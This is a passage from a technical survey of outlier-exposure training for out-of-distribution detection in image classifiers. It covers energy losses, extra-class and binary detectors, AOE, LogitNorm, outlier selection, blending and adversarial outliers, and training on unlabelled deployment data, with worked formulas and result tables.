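$$L_{\mathrm{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\mathrm{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\mathrm{out}} - E(x'))^2\bigr]$$

The first term penalizes only ID inputs with energy above $m_{\mathrm{in}}$, and the second penalizes only outliers with energy below $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\mathrm{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\mathrm{out}} = -5$, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

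In the earlier comparison of energy and confidence, the ID photograph had an energy of −11.19, which is 11.81 above its margin, so its penalty is $11.81^2 = 139.5$. The photograph of a house number had an energy of −7.11, which is 2.11 below its margin, so its penalty is $2.11^2 = 4.5$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives 13.9 and 0.45. If fine-tuning moved the two energies to −24 and −4, both penalties would be zero.

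Since $\partial E / \partial f_i = -p_i$, the gradient of the outlier's penalty on each logit is $2(m_{\mathrm{out}} - E)\,p_i$, or $4.22\,p_i$ for the house number. Gradient descent therefore lowers all its logits, and the largest one most. The gradients on the outlier's logits add up to 4.22, so the average logit falls, whereas in OE they add up to zero. On an ID image, the energy term raises every logit in proportion to its probability, whether or not the top class is correct, because only the classification loss uses the label.

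The energy loss does not constrain how the network distributes probability across classes. In a ten-class network, an outlier with one logit of 4 and nine of −5 has an energy of −4.00 and incurs no penalty, yet the network assigns 99.9% probability to one class. A network trained this way therefore needs the energy score to detect outliers at test time.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the ID and outlier energies. The difference could settle, but the energies did not, because raising every logit on both groups by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Two separate margins made training more stable. Liu and colleagues reported better detection than with OE, but they fine-tuned each network only once. They also scored the OE networks by MSP, so the comparison changes both the score and the loss.

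### An extra class or a separate detector

A more direct approach gives the network an extra output for "none of these". The engineer labels every auxiliary outlier as class $K+1$ and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. At test time, the familiarity score can be one minus the probability of the extra class, or the highest probability among the $K$ known classes.

The extra logit serves as a reference level for the others. The log-odds that an input belongs to some known class are

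$$\log \frac{1 - p(K+1 \mid x)}{p(K+1 \mid x)} = -E(x) - f_{K+1}(x)$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy of the first $K$ logits. For known-class logits of 2, 1 and 0 and an extra logit of 3, the log-odds are $2.41 - 3 = -0.59$, and the extra class has a probability of 64%. Adding a constant to only the known-class logits now changes the loss, so training controls their level relative to the extra logit.

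Another option is a binary classifier that only separates ID inputs from outliers. It can be a separate network or one more output on the original classifier. In the second design, the first $K$ outputs go through a softmax and the last one through its own logistic function. The classification and binary losses act on different outputs and affect each other only through the shared weights. The binary output can also learn from ID images without class labels, which OE and the extra class cannot use directly.

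### Which losses estimate the same quantity

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) examines what each of these losses would produce under ideal conditions. Two scores are equivalent here if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test.

Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, $q(x)$, is the probability that an input came from the ID data rather than the auxiliary outliers:

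$$q(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{ID})\,p(\mathrm{ID})}{p(x \mid \mathrm{ID})\,p(\mathrm{ID}) + p(x \mid \mathrm{out})\,p(\mathrm{out})}$$

The second, $c(x)$, is the probability of the most likely class given that the input is ID. A clear photograph of a truck has a $c$ near 1, while a blurry photograph that could equally be a cat or a dog has a $c$ of about 0.5.

Cross-entropy training of a binary classifier has $q$ as its ideal output, and one minus the probability of the extra class is also $q$. For energy fine-tuning, suppose a given $x$ comes from the ID data a fraction $q$ of the time. The expected energy loss at that point is $q(E - m_{\mathrm{in}})^2 + (1-q)(m_{\mathrm{out}} - E)^2$, which is lowest at the weighted average of the margins:

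$$E^*(x) = q(x)\, m_{\mathrm{in}} + (1 - q(x))\, m_{\mathrm{out}}$$

With the CIFAR-10 margins, the negative energy is $5 + 18q$, so it ranks inputs exactly as $q$ does. The classification loss doesn't change this, because it depends only on differences between logits, and the network can set the logits' overall level separately.

OE gives a different result. At a given $x$, a fraction $q$ of the training signal carries real class labels and the rest carries the uniform target, so the best prediction is a blend of the two. Its top probability is

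$$\mathrm{MSP}^*(x) = q(x)\Bigl(c(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr) + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

The highest known-class probability in a network with an extra class is $q(x)\,c(x)$. This score and the one from the OE formula both combine familiarity with certainty about the class, so they can rank images differently from $q$. Suppose a ten-class network receives an ambiguous image with $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, and a clearer one with $q = 0.6$ and $c = 0.99$. The first image is more familiar as measured by $q$, but the second scores higher on both $qc$ (0.59 versus 0.45) and the OE formula (0.63 versus 0.46).

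A thought experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows where this matters most. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for that side is uniform. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, OE trains the network to give uniform predictions on them too. The MSP is then $1/K$ for both, so no MSP threshold can separate the common side of a coin from a poker chip. A binary classifier separates them easily, and so does $qc$, which is $1/K$ for the coin and about zero for the chip.

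These equivalences hold only for an ideal network trained on unlimited data to the exact minimum of its loss. They also require the auxiliary outliers to cover the whole input space, because $q$ is undefined wherever neither group has any probability. $q$ is the best score only if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, which we usually cannot assume in OOD detection.

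The analysis also helps explain why density models make poor detectors. The exact ID density ranks inputs the same way as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform noise. A network trained to tell photographs from noise learns little about how one kind of photograph differs from another.

### How the equivalent losses perform in practice

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained Wide Residual Networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with OpenImages photographs as auxiliary outliers. The table gives the average share of test outliers that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The averages cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, and leave out OpenImages.

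| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| OE | MSP | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Negative energy | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Extra class | $q$ | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Extra class | $qc$ | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| Binary output on the classifier | $q$ | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Binary output on the classifier | $qc$ | 16.0% | 33.0% |
| Separate binary network | $q$ | 23.5% | 32.5% |

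All of these methods do far better than ordinary training, and they differ little from one another. Over five combinations of ID data and auxiliary outliers, the averages for OE, the extra class and the binary output on the classifier all fell between 18.4% and 19.6%. Energy fine-tuning showed no advantage over OE here, and it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%. The comparison is not quite even, because the energy networks were fine-tuned for 10 epochs while the others trained with outliers from the start.

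Relying on $q$ alone works poorly for some outliers. The separate binary network for CIFAR-10 rejected every OpenImages test photograph but accepted 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary classifier scored by MSP. The binary network had learned to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 images look more like CIFAR-10. Adding class confidence helps with such outliers. In the network with an extra class, switching from $q$ to $qc$ lowered the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted from 72.0% to 55.2%, but raised the share of house-number images accepted from 2.4% to 7.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $qc$ as the safest choice when the test outliers are unknown.

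Sharing a network between the classifier and the binary output also improved outlier detection with the classifier's own MSP on CIFAR-10. The MSP missed 29.3% of outliers, compared with 53.0% after ordinary training, even though training applied no outlier loss to the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-100, sharing the network had almost no effect.

These losses all act on a network's outputs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the features that feed the last layer. Its method, RecOE, learns one low-dimensional subspace that reconstructs ID features well and another that does the same for outlier features. A hinge loss penalizes features that the other group's subspace also reconstructs well. At test time, the score is the reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace. Like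 $q$, this score compares an input with both groups, so it also depends on which outliers the engineer collected.

### AOE: softened predictions as targets

A uniform target treats every known class as equally unlike the outlier. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus then has the same target as an apron, although the bus looks much more like a truck than like a cat. Wan and colleagues call this loss of information over-softening, and argue that it weakens detection. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), uses the network's own prediction as the target after flattening it with a temperature $T$:

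$$q_T(x') = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f(x')/T\bigr)$$

Suppose the network gives the bus logits of 2 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The predicted probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T = 2$, the target is 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, which is flatter but still highest for truck. The gradient on the truck logit is $0.665 - 0.506 = 0.159$, less than half the 0.332 that a uniform target gives.

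The outlier loss has one term that moves the softened prediction toward uniform and another that moves the actual prediction toward the softened one. The first term favors a high $T$ and the second a low one, since the two predictions are equal at $T = 1$. In the version that performed best overall, training updates $T$ and the network's weights together, with $T$ limited to values from 1 to 10. Another version alternates between the two updates. During training, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then declined. The detector does not use $T$ at test time.

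A softened target doesn't preserve the likeness indefinitely. For any $T$ above 1, only the uniform prediction equals its own softened version. If training continued on the bus alone, each new target would be flatter than the last prediction, and the network's prediction would still approach uniform. AOE therefore slows the flattening. How much likeness remains depends on $T$, the length of training and the competing loss on ID images.

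### The separation-margin argument

Wan and colleagues support AOE with a theorem about the separation margin $\Delta$, the average MSP on ID inputs minus the average MSP on outliers. They relate it to the gap between an input's two largest logits. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ are the average gaps on ID inputs and outliers, and $v_o^2$ is the variance of the gap on outliers, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_i}} - g(\mu_o) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g'(\mu_o)\, v_o^2 + \mathcal{R}, \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-t}}$$

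They interpret this as a trade-off in which shrinking the gap on outliers at first increases the possible separation, but shrinking the gap too far reduces that separation through the variance term. A second theorem shows that one training step shrinks the gap less with a softened target than with a uniform one.

The argument assumes that the detector uses the MSP and that $\mu_o$ is at most $\log(K-1)$, which is 2.20 for ten classes. Its remainder $\mathcal{R}$ also includes approximation errors, which need not be small. For example, at $\mu_o = \log(K-1)$ the exact second-order term is zero, but the theorem subtracts $v_o^2/8$, so $\mathcal{R}$ has to include the difference. The second theorem treats a training step as a direct change to the logits, whereas real training changes shared weights.

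Even with these assumptions, the formula does not produce the trade-off. Within the assumed range, both $g$ and $g'$ fall as $\mu_o$ falls, so shrinking the gap on outliers raises the bound if the other quantities stay the same. With ten classes and $v_o^2 = 1$, lowering $\mu_o$ from 2 to 0.5 reduces the total subtracted from 0.57 to 0.22. A uniform target could still do harm by shrinking the gap on ID inputs, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The bound is also only an upper limit on separation, so lowering it would not prove that the actual separation is worse.

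In an appendix, Wan and colleagues give a different argument, that a finite temperature brings the target closest to the true relationship between an outlier and the known classes. But they define that relationship as the network's own prediction plus a little random noise. This assumes that the prediction reflects how the outlier actually relates to the classes, which the argument needs to establish.

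### The control with random labels

Wan and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the softened predictions with random targets, which contain no information about what an outlier resembles. The table gives FPR95, calculated with the same convention in every row.

| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
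| Uniform (OE) | 19.84 | 13.13 | 30.73 | 54.82 |
| One random class | 20.54 | 15.47 | 30.99 | 51.23 |
| Random soft labels | 19.20 | 14.04 | 30.39 | 50.19 |
| Softened prediction, $T$ fixed at 4.5 | 18.70 | 11.35 | 31.92 | 46.30 |
| Softened prediction, $T$ learned (AOE) | 17.44 | 10.62 | 30.09 | 46.12 |

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, random soft labels improve on OE by 0.64 points, compared with 2.40 for AOE. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, they improve on it by 4.63 points, just over half of AOE's 8.70. Part of AOE's gain therefore appears even when the labels reflect no meaningful relation between outliers and classes. Random labels can't account for all of it, because on CIFAR-10 far-OOD they did worse than OE while AOE did better.

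The gain from random labels may be partly noise. If the random labels favor no class, their average is uniform, and the average gradient is the same as in OE. Results also varied between training runs. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, the standard deviations were 2.79 for OE and 4.28 for random soft labels, close to the difference between the two methods' scores. AOE's 4.07-point lead over random soft labels on that benchmark is no more certain. Its 1.76-point lead on CIFAR-10 near-OOD is better supported, with standard deviations of 0.05 for AOE and 1.09 for random soft labels.

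Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 far-OOD came from one test set. FPR95 on house numbers fell from 51.84 to 24.72, while the other three sets improved by 1.6 to 3.8 points. House numbers don't resemble any CIFAR-100 class the way a school bus resembles a truck. Preserving such resemblances might still help indirectly, by improving the features the network learns, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

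### LogitNorm: removing the reward for larger logits

The ordinary classification loss can also make a network overconfident, and changing that loss requires no outliers. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and the others have 1 and 0. Its probability is then 0.665, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 0.867 and lowers the loss to 0.14 without changing the ranking of the classes. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by enlarging its logits.

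Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, measured this on CIFAR-10. The length of the logit vector, $\lVert f \rVert = \sqrt{f_1^2 + \dots + f_K^2}$, grew during training both for ID images and for house numbers that the network had never trained on. Their loss, LogitNorm, divides the logits by this length before the softmax:

$$L_{\mathrm{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}$$

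The logit vector (2, 1, 0) has a length of 2.24, and (4, 2, 0) has a length of 4.47. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.89, 0.45, 0) in both cases, so doubling the logits no longer changes the loss. Training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector, for example by raising the correct logit relative to the others.

The vector that enters the softmax always has length $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss therefore cannot fall below $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$ with $K$ classes, so if $\tau$ is too large, the loss stays high even when the vector's direction is perfect. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, this lower bound is about 0.80. Wei and colleagues used $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which makes the bound practically zero. They tuned $\tau$ on Gaussian noise, so they needed no collected outliers for tuning either. Dividing the logit vector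 by its length worked better than adding a constraint on the length to ordinary cross-entropy.

The OE and LogitNorm losses are unaffected by different changes to the logits. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the OE loss, but it changes the length of the logit vector and therefore the LogitNorm loss. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change the LogitNorm loss, but it changes the OE loss unless the prediction is uniform.

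At test time the detector applies the softmax to the logits without dividing them by their length. In one example, an ordinary network gave both an ID image and an outlier a confidence of 1.0, while a LogitNorm network gave them 0.66 and 0.14. The loss does not require outliers to have small logits, so this difference is an observed result of training and is not guaranteed.

Across six outlier sets, with the MSP as the score, LogitNorm lowered the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. The reduction on CIFAR-100 ranged from 54 points on one set of cropped scene photographs to less than one point on Places365. The six sets did not include the other CIFAR dataset. In the later tests by Wan and colleagues, LogitNorm did worse than the plain MSP on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100.

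## Which outliers to train on: collected, selected, altered and synthetic

OE, energy fine-tuning and the extra class all require auxiliary outliers but don't specify which ones to use. An engineer can collect images from the web, select the most useful ones from a large pool, alter existing ones, or generate new ones. The choice matters because a network may learn to recognize only the outliers it trained on.

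### Noise, generated images and variety

In the 2018 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, using noisy copies of the training images as outliers did not improve the detection of new outliers, although such copies would be the easiest to produce.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the image generator of Lee and colleagues, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained a single classifier for all the test sets using the GAN's images, then fine-tuned it with OE on real images. The table shows average results with the MSP as the score. False alarms are ID inputs wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

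| ID dataset | Training | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | With GAN images | 89.6% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | With GAN images, then OE | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | With GAN images | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | With GAN images, then OE | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The GAN's images raised AUROC slightly on both datasets but also raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10. Real images helped far more. The GAN was weak by later standards, and Hendrycks and colleagues left larger images and text out of this test because the GAN could not generate them reliably.

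Among real images, more varied outliers worked better. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an average AUPR of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so 30 classes probably also meant three times as many images as ten. But the number of images can't be the only factor. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Just 50,000 images from the much more varied 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the whole collection.

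The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Training a handwritten-digit classifier with natural photographs as outliers raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, changed the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### When a few outliers are enough

Some detectors need far fewer outliers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied one-class anomaly detection, where the normal training images have no class labels and the detector only separates normal from anomalous. Their ImageNet-30 benchmark treats one of 30 ImageNet classes, such as dragonflies, as normal and the other 29 as anomalies at test time. They report the AUROC averaged over all choices of normal class.

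The best earlier method, which used no outliers, scored 91.6%. An ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the normal class from other ImageNet-22K pictures scored 97.7%, and about 256 random outliers were enough for it to beat the earlier method.

On ImageNet-30, hypersphere classification (HSC) did better than the binary classifier with fewer than about 32 outliers, and the binary classifier did better with more. HSC gathers normal images around the origin of the feature space and pushes outliers away from it. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, the loss is $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$ for a normal image and $-\log(1 - e^{-\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2})$ for an outlier. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin has a loss of 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Because normal images gather around one point, an unseen kind of anomaly has a fair chance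 of landing elsewhere, even if the training outliers were unrepresentative.

Liznerski and colleagues trained HSC with a single outlier image for each normal class and got an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten of the ImageNet classes. They chose the images by searching for those that maximized AUROC on the test set, so an engineer without test outliers could not have picked them. When they searched for the worst image instead, the AUROC of the binary classifier was 26.3%, far below chance.

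Few outliers suffice here partly because the normal data are uniform. When the researchers reversed the benchmark, so that all classes but one were normal, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well. OOD detection usually involves a classifier with many classes, so its ID data are similarly varied.

Random photographs also work poorly as outliers when anomalies are subtle. The MVTec-AD dataset contains photographs of manufactured items such as screws, and the anomalies are defective ones. A network can separate screws from web photographs without learning what a damaged thread looks like. With ImageNet-22K pictures as outliers, HSC scored about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, compared with about 99% for a leading specialized method. Using more outliers made little difference.

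Liznerski and colleagues also tested a detector that used no collected outliers or normal training images. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and measured whether a picture fitted the name of the normal class better than the word "something". This detector scored 99.88% on ImageNet-30 but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. CLIP had probably seen many of the ImageNet-30 anomaly types during its own training, so the result does not show that a detector can do without outlier images.

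Both the 2018 paper and Liznerski and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers for CIFAR-10. Its creators withdrew the collection in 2020 after critics found derogatory labels and offensive pictures in it. Later researchers have mostly used ImageNet, which is also the source of the OpenOOD outlier sets that Wan and colleagues use.

### Selecting outliers near the boundary

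In a large collection, most pictures look so unlike the ID classes that the network soon learns to make low-confidence predictions on them. Their gradients are then small, so it learns little more from them. One remedy is to give the outliers with the highest loss in each batch more weight in the update, so easy outliers count less. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, detection of the hardest test outliers improved, but detection of easier ones, such as noise, became slightly worse.

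Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, select outliers before each pass through the data instead. They add a second output to the classifier, $w^\top \phi(x)$, which is a weighted sum of the features that feed the last layer. Its target is 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, corresponding to outlier probabilities of 95% and 5%. An output near zero means that the image lies near the boundary between the two groups, so the selection score is

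$$G(x) = -\lvert w^\top \phi(x) \rvert$$

Suppose three auxiliary outliers have outputs of 3.2, 0.4 and −2.5. Their scores are −3.2, −0.4 and −2.5, so POEM ranks the one with an output of 0.4 highest. It skips the outlier at −2.5, although the network misclassifies it as an ID image and weighting by difficulty would probably favor it. Skipping such images may discard some errors the network could learn from, but it also gives some protection against ID images included in the pool by accident.

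The weights $w$ are themselves uncertain, especially early in training. POEM therefore keeps a probability distribution over them, which Bayesian linear regression provides in closed form:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\sigma^{-2} A^{-1} \Phi\, y,\; A^{-1}\bigr), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\Phi$ contains stored feature vectors, $y$ their targets, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\Sigma$ the covariance assumed before seeing any data. For example, suppose there is a single feature, both variances are 1, and two stored examples have features 1 and −1 and targets 3 and −3, respectively. Then $A = 3$, and $w$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.58. With 20 such examples, the mean is 2.86 and the standard deviation is 0.22.

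POEM starts each epoch by drawing one random $w$ from this distribution, a procedure called Thompson sampling. It uses this $w$ to score a pool of 400,000 outliers and keeps the 50,000 with the highest scores. The network then trains for one epoch with the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, and the new features update the distribution. While $w$ is still uncertain, the draws differ, so POEM tries different outliers. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike, and POEM settles on pictures near the estimated boundary.

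On CIFAR-100, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, POEM accepted 15.1% of test outliers. Random selection with the same loss accepted 19.3%, and an earlier method that picks outliers by the network's confidence accepted 20.0%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 2.5%, 4.6% and 4.4%. Tripling the number of random outliers only reduced the CIFAR-100 figure to 19.2%. POEM took 10.3 hours to train, compared with 5.0 hours for random selection. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training.

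The comparison with the earlier method doesn't isolate the benefit of random draws, because the two methods also measure an outlier's usefulness differently. The six test sets included house numbers, textures and scenes, but not the other CIFAR dataset, which is usually much harder to detect. Ming and colleagues also prove that, for two bell-shaped clouds of points, choosing outliers near the boundary improves the guaranteed separation. But the theorem assumes that test outliers come from the same cloud as the training outliers, so it doesn't cover new kinds of outliers.

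### Blending outliers with familiar images

Selection can't help if the pool contains no outliers near the boundary. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found this problem in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, using separate classifiers for aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. They tested each classifier on fine-grained outliers, which were unknown classes from the same dataset, such as new bird species for the bird classifier, and on coarse outliers, which were pictures from the other three datasets. For OE, they trained on web photographs after removing 491,000 that were related to any of the four subjects. OE greatly improved detection of coarse outliers but slightly worsened detection of fine-grained ones.

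In a map of the network's features, the web photographs surrounded the coarse outliers, while many fine-grained outliers lay close to the ID classes or inside them. The researchers' method, MixOE, fills part of this gap with blends. It takes an ID image $x_{\mathrm{in}}$ with label $y_{\mathrm{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\mathrm{out}}$, draws a random share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes both a new image and a new target:

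$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\mathrm{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\mathrm{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.6$, each pixel is 60% bird and 40% outlier. The target is 0.64 for the correct bird and 0.04 for each of the other nine classes. At $\lambda = 0$ the target is uniform, as in OE, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the ordinary label. The network therefore learns to make gradually less confident predictions as an image moves away from the ID data. A second version of MixOE pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of averaging the pixels.

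The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers for 10 epochs. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of outliers detected, relative to ordinary training with the MSP. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The MixOE figures are for the version that pastes patches.

| Classifier | Coarse outliers, OE | Coarse outliers, MixOE | Fine-grained outliers, OE | Fine-grained outliers, MixOE |
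|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | +28.0 | −1.3 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | +5.4 | −1.8 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | +23.2 | −1.0 | +4.3 |

MixOE improved detection of fine-grained outliers in all four cases, but detection rates started low. For unknown birds, the rate rose from about 22% to 27%. MixOE also raised accuracy on the known classes by 1.1 points on average, whereas OE lowered it by 0.3. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that blends close to the ID images acted as extra training examples, since these datasets often have only tens of pictures per class.

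The gain depended on blending ID images with outliers. Blending ID images only with each other improved fine-grained detection by less and rarely helped with coarse outliers. Adding this ID-only blending to plain OE could lower accuracy by as much as 10%, and sometimes made detection worse than it was with ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to conflicting targets for inputs close together in feature space. Wan and colleagues found that MixOE had a worse FPR95 than plain OE on the OpenOOD benchmarks, so it seems to suit narrow classes better than broad ones.

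### Pushing outliers toward harder cases

Another way to make outliers harder is to search for changes that increase the network's mistakes. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) introduces such a method, called DivOE. It addresses two problems. Engineers can hardly know which pictures lie on the boundary between ID and OOD inputs, and OE detects outliers less well when the collected ones lack variety. DivOE therefore uses the collected outliers as starting points for new ones. Its outlier loss has roughly the form

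$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\, H\bigl(\mathcal{U};\, p(\cdot \mid x' + \delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\delta$ is a small change to the image. The input is a collected outlier. In several steps, DivOE follows the gradient of the outlier loss with respect to the pixels, moving in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an altered picture to which the network gives a less uniform prediction. Training then lowers the loss on a mixture of original and altered outliers.

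Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The OE loss is 1.11, close to the minimum of 1.10, and the gradient on the top logit is only 0.07, so the network learns little from the outlier. If a small change to the picture moves the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss rises to 1.61 and the gradient to 0.47, making the picture useful for training again.

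DOE, which Wan and colleagues describe as generating hard outliers through transformations driven by the model, makes the change in the network's weights. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image $x$ by a matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $W(I + A)$ gives

$$W(I + A)x = W(x + Ax)$$

so the changed layer responds to $x$ exactly as the original layer would respond to the altered image $x + Ax$. DOE takes a batch of outliers, searches for a small weight change that raises their loss, and trains the network to do well under that change. It never has to construct the altered images.

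DAL instead looks for the distribution of outliers with the highest loss within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the collected ones. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With two outliers and a limit of 1, DAL could move both by 1, or move one by 2 and leave the other alone. The limit applies to the average, so DAL can concentrate on the outliers where a change raises the loss most. It then trains the network to have low confidence on the resulting distribution.

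Making an outlier harder helps only if it remains an outlier. If an alteration made a picture of a bus look like a truck, the network would learn to be unsure about trucks. Small changes rarely go that far, but they may also fail to produce images that resemble real near-OOD ones. In tests by Wan and colleagues on CIFAR-100, DOE and DAL did better than OE on far-OOD inputs but worse on near-OOD ones, where hard outliers might seem most relevant.

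### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed system receives the very outliers it needs to recognize, mixed with familiar inputs and without labels. WOODS, a method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains on such a mixture without deciding which inputs are which. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the incoming data is OOD. If the detector accepts a share $a_{\mathrm{in}}$ of ID inputs and $a_{\mathrm{out}}$ of OOD inputs, it accepts the following share of the mixture:

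$$a_{\mathrm{mix}} = (1-\pi)\,a_{\mathrm{in}} + \pi\, a_{\mathrm{out}}$$

WOODS minimizes $a_{\mathrm{mix}}$ under two constraints, which it checks on separate labelled ID data. The detector must accept a set share of ID inputs, such as 95%, and the classification error must stay below a limit. With $a_{\mathrm{in}}$ fixed, $a_{\mathrm{mix}}$ can fall only if the detector rejects more outliers. If 20% of the mixture is OOD and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs, it accepts 82% of the mixture. If it learns to accept only 5% of OOD inputs, that share falls to 77%. In practice, training replaces these counts with smooth losses and increases a penalty whenever the network violates a constraint.

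The argument holds only if the familiar part of the mixture resembles the labelled ID data. If deployment adds blur that the labelled images lack, the detector can also lower $a_{\mathrm{mix}}$ by rejecting blurred ID images, without violating the constraints. The signal is also weak when outliers are rare. With 1% OOD inputs, even perfect detection lowers $a_{\mathrm{mix}}$ by less than one percentage point.

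Other methods sort the unlabelled inputs first and then train on the result. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort them into three groups. Their method, PSA, first trains the network on labelled images for 30 epochs, then computes the negative energy of each labelled image and uses two percentiles of these values as thresholds. On CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image that scores above the 90th percentile joins the ID data, with the network's prediction as its label. An image below the 30th percentile joins the outliers. PSA leaves out the images in between for that epoch and sorts the unlabelled images again in the next.

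PSA applies the ordinary classification loss to the chosen ID images and the OE loss to the chosen outliers. Another loss pulls together the features of images in the same class, treating all the outliers as one extra class. At the end, PSA retrains the network with the final assignments.

The lower threshold can let many ID images into the outlier group. If unlabelled ID images had the same scores as the labelled ones, PSA would put 30% of them among the outliers, add 10% to the ID data and discard 60%. The proportion of ID images in the outlier group also depends on how common they are in the unlabelled data. Suppose 1,000 unlabelled images include 100 ID images, and 80% of the other 900 fall below the threshold. The outlier group then contains 30 ID images and 720 real outliers, so 4% of it is ID. If half of the 1,000 images were ID, that figure would be 27%.

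Peng and colleagues tested PSA with CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled mixture. The two datasets share some kinds of object, and test pictures of these shared kinds count as ID, whichever test set they come from. The table gives the average share of test outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, with the MSP as the score.

| Use of the unlabelled images | Outliers accepted |
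|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.0% |
| Plain OE | 50.5% |
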